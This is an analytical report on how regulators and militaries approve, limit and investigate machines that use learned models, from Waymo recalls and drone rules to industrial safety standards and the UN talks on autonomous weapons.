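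The California DMV withdrew Waymo's permission to drive on freeways but not on city streets. Defining permission by operating domain allows this kind of partial withdrawal, which is an advantage because a regulator that can only ban the whole service may hesitate to act. The effect went beyond California, as Waymo stopped freeway driving in all five areas where it had offered it, namely the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

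The ban is consistent with Waymo's low injury rate. The company's comparison with human drivers leaves out freeways, and cars can enter closed lanes many times before one hits a worker. Eleven incidents in 40 days gave the DMV a reason to act before a worker was hit. The three cars at Burlingame also seem to show identical software making the same mistake in the same place.

Waymo's first recall covers closed lanes, and the second covers intersections where a police officer directs traffic. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) lists 4,488 cars in each recall, apparently the whole fleet, though The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* mentions a report of 3,871. Waymo had fixed the police-signal fault with a software update before it filed the recall. It had no fix for closed lanes by 30 November, so its remedy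 was to keep the cars off freeways. The company called the recalls a standard part of its safety approach.

A software recall reaches every connected car within days, but it's harder to tell whether it worked than with a new brake hose. The June recall concerned much the same hazard (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*), but the cars kept entering closures in the autumn. In November 2025, Waymo finished an update that was supposed to stop its cars from passing stopped school buses. A year later NHTSA began to investigate whether the update had worked, and found that most of the reported incidents had happened after it, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. The fleet grew in that year, so a count of incidents can't show whether each car got better or worse, but it does show that the update didn't end the problem.

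### Drones beyond the operator's sight

Drone delivery is impractical if someone has to watch every drone, so regulators mainly have to decide when a company may fly beyond the operator's sight. Under Part 107, the basic US rule for small drones, the pilot or an observer must be able to see the aircraft. Companies that want to fly farther have applied to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for individual waivers or exemptions. Delivery companies such as Wing and Zipline also obtained air-carrier certificates, as a small airline would.

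In August 2025 the FAA proposed a general rule, Part 108, to replace this case-by-case system. Smaller operations would need a permit, and larger or riskier ones would need a certificate, which requires more oversight. The manufacturer would declare that its drone meets technical standards the FAA has accepted, which would bring drones closer to the self-certification that American carmakers use. This approach could suit a drone with a neural network if the FAA accepted a standard such as ASTM's for runtime monitors.

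European drone rules depend on the risk of the flight. The lowest-risk flights need no permission, but the operator has to keep the drone in sight. For most flights beyond sight, the operator fills in a risk assessment called SORA. It scores the danger to people on the ground based on the drone's size and speed and the number of people below, and the danger to other aircraft based on the airspace. The operator can lower the ground score with measures such as a parachute. Together, the two scores give one of six levels. At the lower levels the operator can often declare that it meets a requirement, while at the highest the drone needs a certificate from the EU Aviation Safety Agency (EASA).

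For simple flights, an operator can take a shortcut by declaring that it will follow a standard scenario. This allows flights beyond the pilot's sight, up to one kilometre away or two with observers, over ground the operator controls in a thinly populated area. The drone must carry the right class label.

SORA has no special category for machine learning. If the parcel drone's detector decides whether a garden is clear, the operator has to justify relying on it, as with any other safeguard. EASA proposed detailed guidance on trustworthy AI in aviation in November 2025, and in earlier papers it asked for much the same evidence as AMLAS requires. A company can avoid some of this work by keeping the most important safeguard simple. For example, SORA requires a way to keep a drone from leaving its planned area, and a position check and a motor cut-off can do this without a neural network.

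### Safety functions in industrial machines

Industrial engineers rate each safety function, such as stopping a robot arm when someone enters its cell, by how rarely it may fail dangerously. The general standard, IEC 61508, has four safety integrity levels. At level 2, a function in continuous use may fail dangerously once every one million to ten million hours. ISO 13849, which machine builders use more often, has a similar scale, and robot cells commonly have to meet its equivalent of level 2.

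Engineers calculate the failure rate of a relay or a brake from how often its parts break. For ordinary software, they follow a strict development process and check the code. Neither method suits a neural network, which doesn't wear out and has no readable logic. Showing by testing alone that a network meets level 2 would take about three million hours without a failure, or 342 years on a single machine. A typical detector would also fail far too often. If a worker enters the cell ten times an hour and the detector misses one entry in 1,000, it fails once every 100 hours, which is 10,000 times the rate level 2 allows.

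The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 advises against using AI to correct faults at safety integrity level 2 or above. A 2024 technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469, is less restrictive and describes ways to use AI, including having a conventional safety function supervise it. Most robot makers already do this, using a neural network to choose which part to pick up and a certified laser scanner to stop the arm.

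The EU Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, gives makers another reason to keep learned models out of safety functions. Makers can assess most machines themselves and attach the CE mark. But an independent body must assess safety components "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", and any such system built into a machine to perform a safety function. A robot with a laser scanner and a learned picking model falls outside this category because the model performs no safety function.

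The phrase "self-evolving" is ambiguous. Most detectors stop learning before they leave the factory, so a maker could argue that the model no longer evolves and that the maker can therefore do its own assessment of the machine. An inspector could reply that the model's behaviour evolved from data during training and that nobody wrote its rules. The inspector's reading fits the rule's purpose better, because a frozen network is as hard to check as one that keeps learning. If authorities accept the maker's reading, many learned safety functions could reach factories without an outside assessment.

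The regulation also requires some machines to keep data on their safety software's decisions for one year and a log of new safety software versions for five years. An investigator could use these records to find out which model was running when someone got hurt.

### The Cyber Resilience Act and the AI Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act addresses cyberattacks, not detection errors. It covers most products with software, including many industrial robots, and requires secure default settings and security updates, normally for at least five years. According to *Regulating Autonomy* in Inside Unmanned Systems, makers have had to report certain security problems since 11 September 2026, and the main duties apply from 11 December 2027. Makers must send a warning within 24 hours about any vulnerability that attackers are already using. Cars and certified aircraft have their own cybersecurity rules,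 and the Act excludes products made only for defence.

This law should make it harder to tamper with a robot's model or safety settings, but a robot that is secure against tampering can still fail to detect a person's hand.

The AI Act addresses the model more directly. It classes an AI system as high-risk if the system is a safety component of a product that needs an outside assessment under certain EU laws. The maker then has to manage risks, check the quality of its training data, keep logs, allow for human oversight and show that the system is accurate and robust. These duties were due to apply to AI in products from August 2027, but in May 2026 EU lawmakers agreed to delay them to 2 August 2028.

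The Act affects these machines mostly indirectly. Cars and drones have their own EU safety laws, and lawmakers must take the Act's requirements into account when they next write detailed rules under those laws. The May 2026 agreement treats machinery similarly by letting the European Commission add AI requirements under the Machinery Regulation. Makers gain by dealing with one set of rules instead of two. For the public, the promised checks on AI in cars, drones and robots depend on rules that officials have yet to write. The Act also exempts military systems.

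| Machine and place | Who accepts the evidence | Learned safety functions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Automated car, UN rules | An approval authority | Same safety case as other software |
| Automated car, China | Officials and an outside laboratory | Same reviews and tests as other software |
| Driverless taxi, California | The DMV | Same permit criteria as other software |
| Drone beyond sight, EU | An aviation authority, or the operator for simple flights | No separate category yet |
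| Industrial machine, EU | The maker, or an independent body | Outside assessment if "self-evolving" |

### Rules based on origin

The US has also begun to restrict which machines may enter its market based on where they or their parts come from. Like safety approval, these measures can block a product from sale, but they involve no test of how well the machine works.

The Commerce Department's connected-vehicle rule took effect in March 2025. Starting with model year 2027, it bars certain software for communications and automated driving if the supplier has ties to China or Russia. The ban on communications hardware starts with model year 2030, because carmakers said they needed longer to find new suppliers. Companies must file a declaration at least 60 days before they first import or sell an affected car. Inside Unmanned Systems points out that the rule covers only the subsystems through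 which a foreign supplier could collect data or send updates.

For drones, the restriction comes from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which has to authorise radio equipment before anyone can sell it. In December 2025 the FCC added foreign-made drones and their critical components to its Covered List, which bars them from receiving new authorisations. In January 2026 it granted an exemption until 1 January 2027 to drones on a Pentagon-approved list and drones that count as American under federal purchasing rules. Drones that already had an authorisation can stay on sale.

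*US-Designed AI Chips Power Foreign Drones at CES* (McNabb, 2026) gives the example of the Antigravity A1, a camera drone from a Chinese-incubated brand that uses an AI chip from the American company Ambarella. If its radio was authorised before the ruling, the drone can stay on sale, but a revised version that needs a new authorisation could be blocked despite the American chip.

Tariffs followed in August 2026, on the same day that Washington eased exports of its own drones. Using figures from DLA Piper, the duties are:

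| Import | Duty | From |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Drones over 25 kg, drones with thermal cameras, docking stations, some critical parts | 100% | 3 September 2026 |
| Other drones of 25 kg or less | 25% | 3 September 2026 |
| Further components | 25% | 9 February 2027 |
| Qualifying products from the EU, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Switzerland and Liechtenstein | 15% at most | With the duty above |
| Qualifying British products | 10% at most | With the duty above |

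The lower rates apply only if substantially all the critical parts and technology come from the US or the listed allies, so the full duty may apply to a German drone with Chinese motors. Companies that build factories in the US can apply for relief.

The origin rules do address a danger that an ordinary safety test wouldn't reveal in advance. A government that can give orders to a supplier could have it send a harmful update to every car or drone at once. The US government also worries about drones that send data abroad through software their operators can't control. Inside Unmanned Systems expects buyers to ask drone makers for lists of parts and software and for proof of who controls updates. Another benefit of the rules is that these records would help a maker find every drone that has a faulty model.

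The rules do little for ordinary safety. They can allow an American drone whose detector misses people at dusk while blocking a Chinese drone with a much better detector. Critics, including DJI and many of its American customers, say the restrictions raise prices and remove equipment that has no equally good substitute. A rescue team that imports a $6,000 drone with a thermal camera now owes another $6,000 in duty. The restrictions may also make flying less safe in some cases, since operators who can't get or afford a new model will fly old drones for longer.

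American manufacturers also pay, because the tariffs cover some of the foreign motors, speed controllers and batteries that they use. The government's own investigation found that they depend heavily on these parts. The case for the rules therefore rests mainly on national security and industrial policy. That case may be good, but making drones safe still requires the FAA's tests and standards.

### Kits, online imports and home-built machines

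Approval rules depend on a company selling a finished machine, and some machines have no such company. In 2016 the American start-up Comma.ai planned to sell a device that would steer and brake certain ordinary cars. NHTSA asked for evidence that the device was safe. The company cancelled the product and published its driving software, openpilot, for anyone to use. It later sold a small computer with cameras, and owners install the software themselves. Each part is legal to sell, and the owner combines them into a driving system. A regulator can still act against a seller whose product is dangerous, but it has no finished system to approve.

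Authorities often can't reach the sellers of online imports. EU law requires many products to have a responsible company or person inside the EU, but this may be little more than a postal address. The European Commission counted about 4.6 billion low-value parcels entering the EU in 2024, or 12 million a day. Inspecting each one for ten minutes would take two million hours a day. Customs officers therefore can check only a few parcels and must rely on online shops to remove products after a warning.

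Small parcels have also been a weak point for American rules. Inside Unmanned Systems notes that goods worth less than $800 could enter with very little scrutiny. The US suspended the duty exemption for these parcels in August 2025, which means more paperwork and fewer cheap shipments, but the change doesn't help an inspector recognise a flight controller labelled as a toy part. Inside Unmanned Systems expects regulators to pursue manufacturers, importers and distributors rather than hobbyists who order drones.

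After a machine is modified, the evidence used to approve it no longer describes the product. Suppose a factory buys an approved robot and replaces its vision model to speed up picking. Under the Machinery Regulation, a company that makes a substantial change affecting safety takes on the manufacturer's duties and has to assess the machine again. The rule is sensible, but the factory has to recognise that a new model file counts as such a change. An inspector would probably not notice the new model, since the arm and its CE mark would look the same, unless the robot could report the model's hash. These duties don't apply to private individuals who modify their own machines for their own use.

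Home-built machines face fairly light rules. In the US, a person may build up to five radio devices for personal use without FCC authorisation, provided they don't come from a kit and aren't for sale. In the EU, anyone may fly a home-built drone of up to 25 kg without a class label, as long as they keep it in sight and well away from people and buildings. A company that builds a robot for its own factory has more obligations, because the Machinery Regulation treats it as the manufacturer even though it doesn't sell the robot.

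These exemptions are reasonable for hobbyists, who build few machines and rarely hurt anyone. Ending them would do little to prevent attacks, because someone who builds a drone to attack people can ignore the stricter rules.

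## Military review, human command and investigation after a strike

The government that fields a military drone checks it against the law of war, and no outside authority has to approve the drone before it flies. Most of that law is in the Geneva Conventions and Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty. Russia and Ukraine have joined the protocol. The United States hasn't, but it accepts the basic rules on choosing targets as customary law, which binds every state.

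### Distinction, proportionality and precaution

Distinction means soldiers may attack only fighters and military objectives. A fuel store, for example, is a military objective only if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage at the time. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. Precaution requires the people planning an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target, and to call off the attack if it turns out to be civilian.

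A detector can help distinguish military targets from civilian objects when the target is something only armies have, such as a battle tank. It can't determine whether a propane tank is a lawful target, because one that supplies an army looks the same as one that supplies a family's kitchen. A person has to decide that before launch, using intelligence that may be out of date by the time the drone arrives. The law also protects soldiers who are surrendering, and a detector trained on vehicles won't detect a crew's white flag.

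Proportionality is harder still, since the detector produces the same output for a battle tank on an empty road as for one parked beside a school. Precaution is a problem for any drone without a radio link, because nobody can call it back. Either its software has to break off the attack, or the commander has to choose a time and place where civilians are very unlikely to be near.

### Reviewing a drone whose targets are software

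Under Article 36 of the protocol, a state that develops or acquires a new weapon must determine whether using it would break international law in some or all circumstances. The article sets no procedure and doesn't require the state to publish the result. The United States also reviews its weapons, under its own policy.

Suppose an army wants to buy a drone that can search an area and attack battle tanks without a pilot. The reviewer, a military lawyer working with engineers, first has to decide what the weapon consists of. The reviewer can learn almost nothing from the airframe about what the drone will attack, so the review has to cover the warhead, the installed model, the list of target classes and the confidence threshold together, and record the hash of each file.

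The lawyer then checks for outright bans, such as the one on weapons whose fragments X-rays can't detect. An ordinary explosive warhead passes. The engineers' part is to find out how well the drone distinguishes tanks from other vehicles in the places where the army will use it. Suppose tests show that it selects 80% of the tanks it sees and 1% of the civilian vehicles:

| Search area | Tanks there | Civilian vehicles there | Tanks selected | Civilian vehicles selected | Civilian share of selections |
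| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Front line | 20 | 5 | 16 | 0.05 | 0.3% |
| Edge of a town | 2 | 100 | 1.6 | 1 | 38% |

The drone is the same in both rows, so a yes or no from the reviewer would be of little use. A sensible review would approve the drone only for areas that civilians have left, in the light and weather that the tests covered. A commander who sends it to the edge of a town would break the conditions of the review, even if the software works as tested.

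### When an update needs a new review

Article 36 doesn't mention software updates, but it is reasonable to require a new review when an update affects what the drone attacks, how often it is wrong, or where the army will use it.

| Change | New legal review? |
| --- | --- |
| New propellers, same software | No |
| Same model compiled for another chip | Only if a comparison shows that its decisions have changed |
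| Lower confidence threshold | Yes, because the drone will select more civilian vehicles |
| New target class | Yes |
| Same software, new region | Yes, unless the earlier tests covered similar places |

Adding a target class can be a very small change. A detector trained on COCO already recognises people, buses and trucks, and a settings file determines which of them the drone acts on. A technician could edit one line and turn a drone that attacks trucks into one that attacks people. A reviewer who recorded only the model's hash would not detect the change.

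An army that revises a drone every three weeks would need about 17 legal reviews a year for that drone alone if it reviewed each revision. It could avoid most of them by approving a range of changes in advance. A new model could then go into service without a new legal opinion if it kept the approved classes and stayed below the approved error rates on a fixed set of tests. The army would need to replace the test pictures regularly to keep developers from tuning the model to them.

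### American and British policy

The best-known national policy is US Directive 3000.09. Ashton Carter, then deputy defence secretary, issued the first version in 2012, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). The January 2023 edition, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it doesn't ban self-targeting drones. The word "appropriate" is broad enough that a commander could exercise that judgement by deciding where and when to launch, without anyone approving the particular target.

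The directive also calls for realistic testing, including against an enemy's countermeasures. A weapon has to complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it has to stop or get input from an operator. If its behaviour changes, for example through machine learning, the developers have to test it again.

Most self-targeting weapons also need approval from senior officials, with exceptions for some defensive systems that a person supervises. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises American lawmakers, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering must approve a weapon before formal development. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research and engineering. The deputy secretary can waive this review in cases of "urgent military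 need".

It's hard to tell whether the review has ever stopped anything. An older Breaking Defense report suggested that no programme had been required to go through it, either because none qualified or because those that did had received waivers. DefenseScoop wrote in June 2026 that the Pentagon had said little about which weapons the policy had been applied to. A law summarised by AGORA, a database of AI legislation, now requires the Pentagon to report each waiver to Congress within 30 days, with the reason, its expected duration and a description of the weapon.

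The 2023 requirements may already have changed. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum directing the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", according to Senator Ruben Gallego's office. That deadline fell on 3 September. A week after the signing, Gallego (2026) asked the defence secretary in a letter how the Pentagon would limit the risks if the revision shortened testing or reduced human judgement. His concern is reasonable because the Pentagon had already cut the office that oversees operational testing.

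Britain's policy, published in June 2022, requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. Under the policy, this could mean supervising the weapon in real time or setting its operating limits beforehand. The tank-hunting drone could therefore comply without a radio link if a commander had set its target class, area and time. In practice, the British and American policies allow much the same weapons, but their legal footing differs. Britain has joined Additional Protocol I and is obliged to other states to carry out Article 36 reviews, while a president can change the American policy with a memorandum.

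### The UN talks up to November 2026

Governments discuss common rules under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. Since 2024 an expert group chaired by the Netherlands has worked on a draft that delegates call the rolling text. The campaign group Article 36 (2025) describes the draft as treating human control in two tiers, prohibitions and positive obligations. Under such an approach, states would ban weapons that people can't adequately control and accept limits on the rest.

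The December 2025 version of CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025) calls for a responsible chain of command in which a human assesses the legal obligations, and for states to restrict the types of target, duration, area and number of engagements a weapon can undertake autonomously. The draft's ban is less clear than these limits. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) objected that the draft doesn't make a lack of human control a ground for prohibition, and that the drafters had deleted a demand for effects to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. Dropping "traceable" matters most after a strike, because investigators depend on records.

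In September 2026 the 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed on a text that defines lethal autonomous weapons, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Campaigners accused the US and Russia of trying to weaken it. According to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), 76 states were by then ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft, including 70 of the convention's parties (55%). The same group counts 130 states that have at some point supported a binding instrument in general terms.

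The CCW takes decisions by consensus, so a majority wasn't enough when the parties met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November to decide on the next step.

| Position in November 2026 | States |
| --- | --- |
| Proposed starting negotiations on new rules | Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand, Panama |
| Supported a new protocol or were willing to accept one | Ukraine, China and Iran, among others |
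| Wanted an instrument that might or might not be binding | France, Germany, United Kingdom |
| Opposed or resisted binding rules | United States, Russia, Israel, South Korea, Japan, Turkey |

The rows are approximate. The entries for Ukraine, China and Iran come from a Guardian report that Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026) summarises. Two EU diplomats counted Britain among the states that resisted. China's willingness may also require it to give up little. In a 2022 paper for the talks, China described unacceptable weapons as ones that, among other things, nobody can stop once started and that keep learning by themselves. A drone with a frozen detector doesn't keep learning, so a ban on those terms wouldn't cover it.

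*'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Russia objected to the agenda on the first day of the UN talks and kept out observers such as the European Union, so delegates had to continue informally. The US proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. At about 4:30 on Saturday morning, the parties agreed to "elaborate" an instrument and have the experts report back in 2028. The decision doesn't mention a binding treaty. *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the UN's disarmament chief called the decision a "significant achievement". The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules.

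The US, Russia and Israel argue that existing humanitarian law is sufficient, while the Red Cross says it doesn't adequately address the risks of autonomous weapons, according to The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026). The three countries have a point about deliberate crimes, since attacking a civilian petrol station is already illegal and a new treaty wouldn't change that. Their argument is weaker for accidents, because existing law requires feasible precautions but doesn't specify how long a drone may search or what it must record. A commander can let a drone search near a town for an hour and claim afterwards that no better precaution was feasible.

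The supporters could also negotiate a treaty elsewhere without the states that object, as others did for landmines and cluster munitions. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who worked on the cluster munitions treaty, told the Guardian that such a negotiation can take as little as 15 months. The treaty would probably have stronger rules but leave out several of the most important armies.

### Limits on a single mission

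An army can limit what a drone may do without waiting for a treaty. A commander can state the limits in an order, and technicians can copy them into a mission file on the drone. For the tank-hunting drone, the file might contain a four-by-three-kilometre rectangle, a time window from 05:00 to 05:40, the class "tank" and a maximum of one strike. A runtime monitor can enforce the area and the time.

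A shorter search reduces the risk of a mistake because the drone sees fewer civilian vehicles:

*vehicles seen = speed × width of view × time × vehicles per unit of area*

The drone flies at 20 metres a second with a view 200 metres wide, so it covers 2.4 square kilometres in ten minutes. With five civilian vehicles per square kilometre, it sees 12. If it wrongly selects 1% of civilian vehicles as targets and finds no tank first, it has about an 11% chance of attacking a civilian vehicle. In 40 minutes it sees 48, and the chance rises to 38%.

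An area limit is only as reliable as the drone's estimate of its position. If jamming blocks GPS and the drone has to locate itself by matching camera images to stored terrain, which can be wrong by 300 metres, the commander should draw the rectangle 300 metres inside the true boundary on every side. That reduces a 4 by 3 kilometre area to 3.4 by 2.4 kilometres, about two-thirds of its original size.

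A commander can easily limit the number of strikes when launching one drone with one warhead. This is harder with a group of ten, because drones without radio links can't signal to one another that the target has already been hit. The commander can then limit the number of strikes only by launching fewer drones.

Target type is the hardest limit to define well. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) reports that Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, whether by design or in practice. A drone that should break off an attack when a child is near has to recognise the child, so enforcing the ban by requiring detectors that have no class for people would remove that safeguard. Only the code that uses the class shows whether it serves to protect people or target them.

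### Checking limits when the airframe stays the same

An army can verify the limits on its own drones. An officer signs the mission file, and before launch the drone uses attestation to prove which model, class list and mission file it has loaded. This check happens on the ground, so it works even if the drone has no link in flight. The officer's unit keeps a copy of the signed file so an inspector can later compare the orders with the strike.

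A foreign inspector can learn much less about a drone's software. Inspectors under nuclear treaties count missiles and launchers, which are hard to hide. Two drones that look identical may carry different software, and a technician can change the software on either one within minutes of the inspector leaving. Attestation during the visit would prove only what the drone was running at that moment.

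| Limit | What the hardware shows | What only the software shows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Target type | Almost nothing | The model, the class list and the code that uses it |
| Area | The greatest range | The permitted boundary |
| Duration | The longest possible flight | The permitted time |
| Number of strikes | The number of warheads carried | Whether a group keeps to its total |

Two states could therefore agree to limit batteries or fuel tanks to 20 minutes of flight, and inspectors could check that with reasonable confidence, but they couldn't check a promise to attack only battle tanks. The best evidence about target type would probably come from wreckage or from a pattern of strikes that doesn't fit the promise.

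### Investigating a strike

Investigators start by making the wreck safe, since some drones carry a charge to destroy the electronics. They photograph the parts where they lie, remove the storage and copy every bit without writing anything to the original. They calculate a hash of the copy and record who has handled it, so a court can confirm that nobody changed the contents. They can then run the recovered model on pictures of the place to see what it detects.

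| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model and class list | What the drone could select | What it selected that day |
| Mission file | Where, when and what the operators told it to attack | Whether the drone stayed within those limits |
| Log | The object it selected and its confidence | Who gave the order |
| Component serial numbers | The first buyer of a part | Who launched the drone |

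The log is the most useful record, and it needs hardly any storage. At 100 bytes a frame and 30 frames a second, 40 minutes of detections take up 7.2 megabytes, and a small picture of the chosen object adds very little to that size. The explosion can destroy the storage, although the module from the Zaporizhzhia attack survived.

Finding the country behind a strike is usually easier than finding the unit. Terrain images stored on a drone may show its route back towards the launch site. If drones at several crash sites carry files with the same hash, they probably got their software from the same supplier or unit. Investigators can combine these clues with radar tracks, intercepted calls and prisoners' testimony, but the data on a drone's chip seldom includes the commander's name.

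Ideally, neither side in the war would run the investigation. Additional Protocol I provides for an international fact-finding commission, but both states have to accept its authority, and Russia withdrew its acceptance in 2019. Ukraine therefore collects most of the evidence itself. It could make its findings more convincing by giving foreign laboratories a copy of the storage along with the hash.

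### Encryption, self-destruction and responsibility

Strong encryption prevents investigators from reading the model, the mission file and the log. They can still record the serial numbers, identify the type of computer and see that there is no control antenna. A self-destruct charge may destroy this evidence too, leaving only witness accounts, radar data and the damage from the strike.

Governments can't treat encryption alone as a sign of guilt, because a law-abiding army also wants to keep a captured drone from revealing its routes and software. Such an army can still keep signed copies of its mission files and the decryption keys with an inspector outside the unit, and release them after a suspicious strike. But an army that wants to hide an attack can refuse to open its records, or keep none.

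Even complete records don't settle who is responsible. According to Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026), the accountability section of the UN draft says that responsibility can't be transferred to machines. A commander's responsibility depends largely on intent. Someone who knowingly sends a drone with a "propane tank" class to a civilian petrol station has chosen a civilian target, and the mission file is evidence of that choice. If a drone approved for use against tanks hits a bus by mistake, prosecutors would struggle to show that anyone meant to attack civilians. They might have a case if the commander ignored the conditions of the weapons review or had seen earlier drones make the same mistake.

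Under Additional Protocol I, a state is responsible for everything its armed forces do, and it owes compensation when they break the rules. This liability doesn't depend on one person's intent, and the state can't avoid it by blaming a supplier's model.

### States that reject the rules

A common objection is that these rules bind only those who accept them. Although Russia has joined Additional Protocol I, Ukrainian officials say it tested self-targeting drones on petrol stations in a city. A country that limits its own drones may also fear losing to one that doesn't. Finland, Poland and the Baltic states left the landmine treaty in the winter of 2025–26 because they wanted mines to defend against Russia, which had never joined.

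Supporters of rules can answer that states often obey them so that the enemy will too. Britain and Germany both held large stocks of poison gas in the Second World War but didn't use it on each other's troops, partly because each feared retaliation in kind. This kind of restraint works only if each side can see the other's violations. A gas attack is obvious, but a drone that chose its own target can look exactly like one with a pilot. Reciprocity is therefore more promising for limits whose violation leaves visible traces, such as a promise not to send self-targeting drones into cities, than for rules about how the software works. The Guardian report also cites the US as saying that Trump and President Xi Jinping discussed human control of autonomous weapons in November. An understanding between the two countries would affect more of the world's production than a treaty without them.

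Legal liability takes effect slowly and reaches only some people. In March 2024 the International Criminal Court issued arrest warrants for two Russian commanders over missile strikes on Ukraine's electricity network. The court can't arrest them while they stay in Russia, but the warrants don't expire and will restrict where they can travel for the rest of their lives. Compensation could eventually matter more. The Council of Europe has kept a register of war damage in Ukraine since 2023, and good forensic records would help families prove a claim, though nobody has settled how Russia would pay.

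Sanctions need less cooperation from the state that broke the rules, because they also apply to its suppliers. When investigators publish what they find in a wreck, other sellers have a reason to check their customers, although the state can easily find new intermediaries.

Many countries that buy weapons want to obey the law. A European army that acquires a self-targeting drone must conduct an Article 36 legal review, so its lawyers can demand the drone's error rates, the list of object classes it recognises and a log before they approve the purchase. If several armies asked for the same things, drone makers would have a commercial reason to provide them, even without a treaty in 2028.
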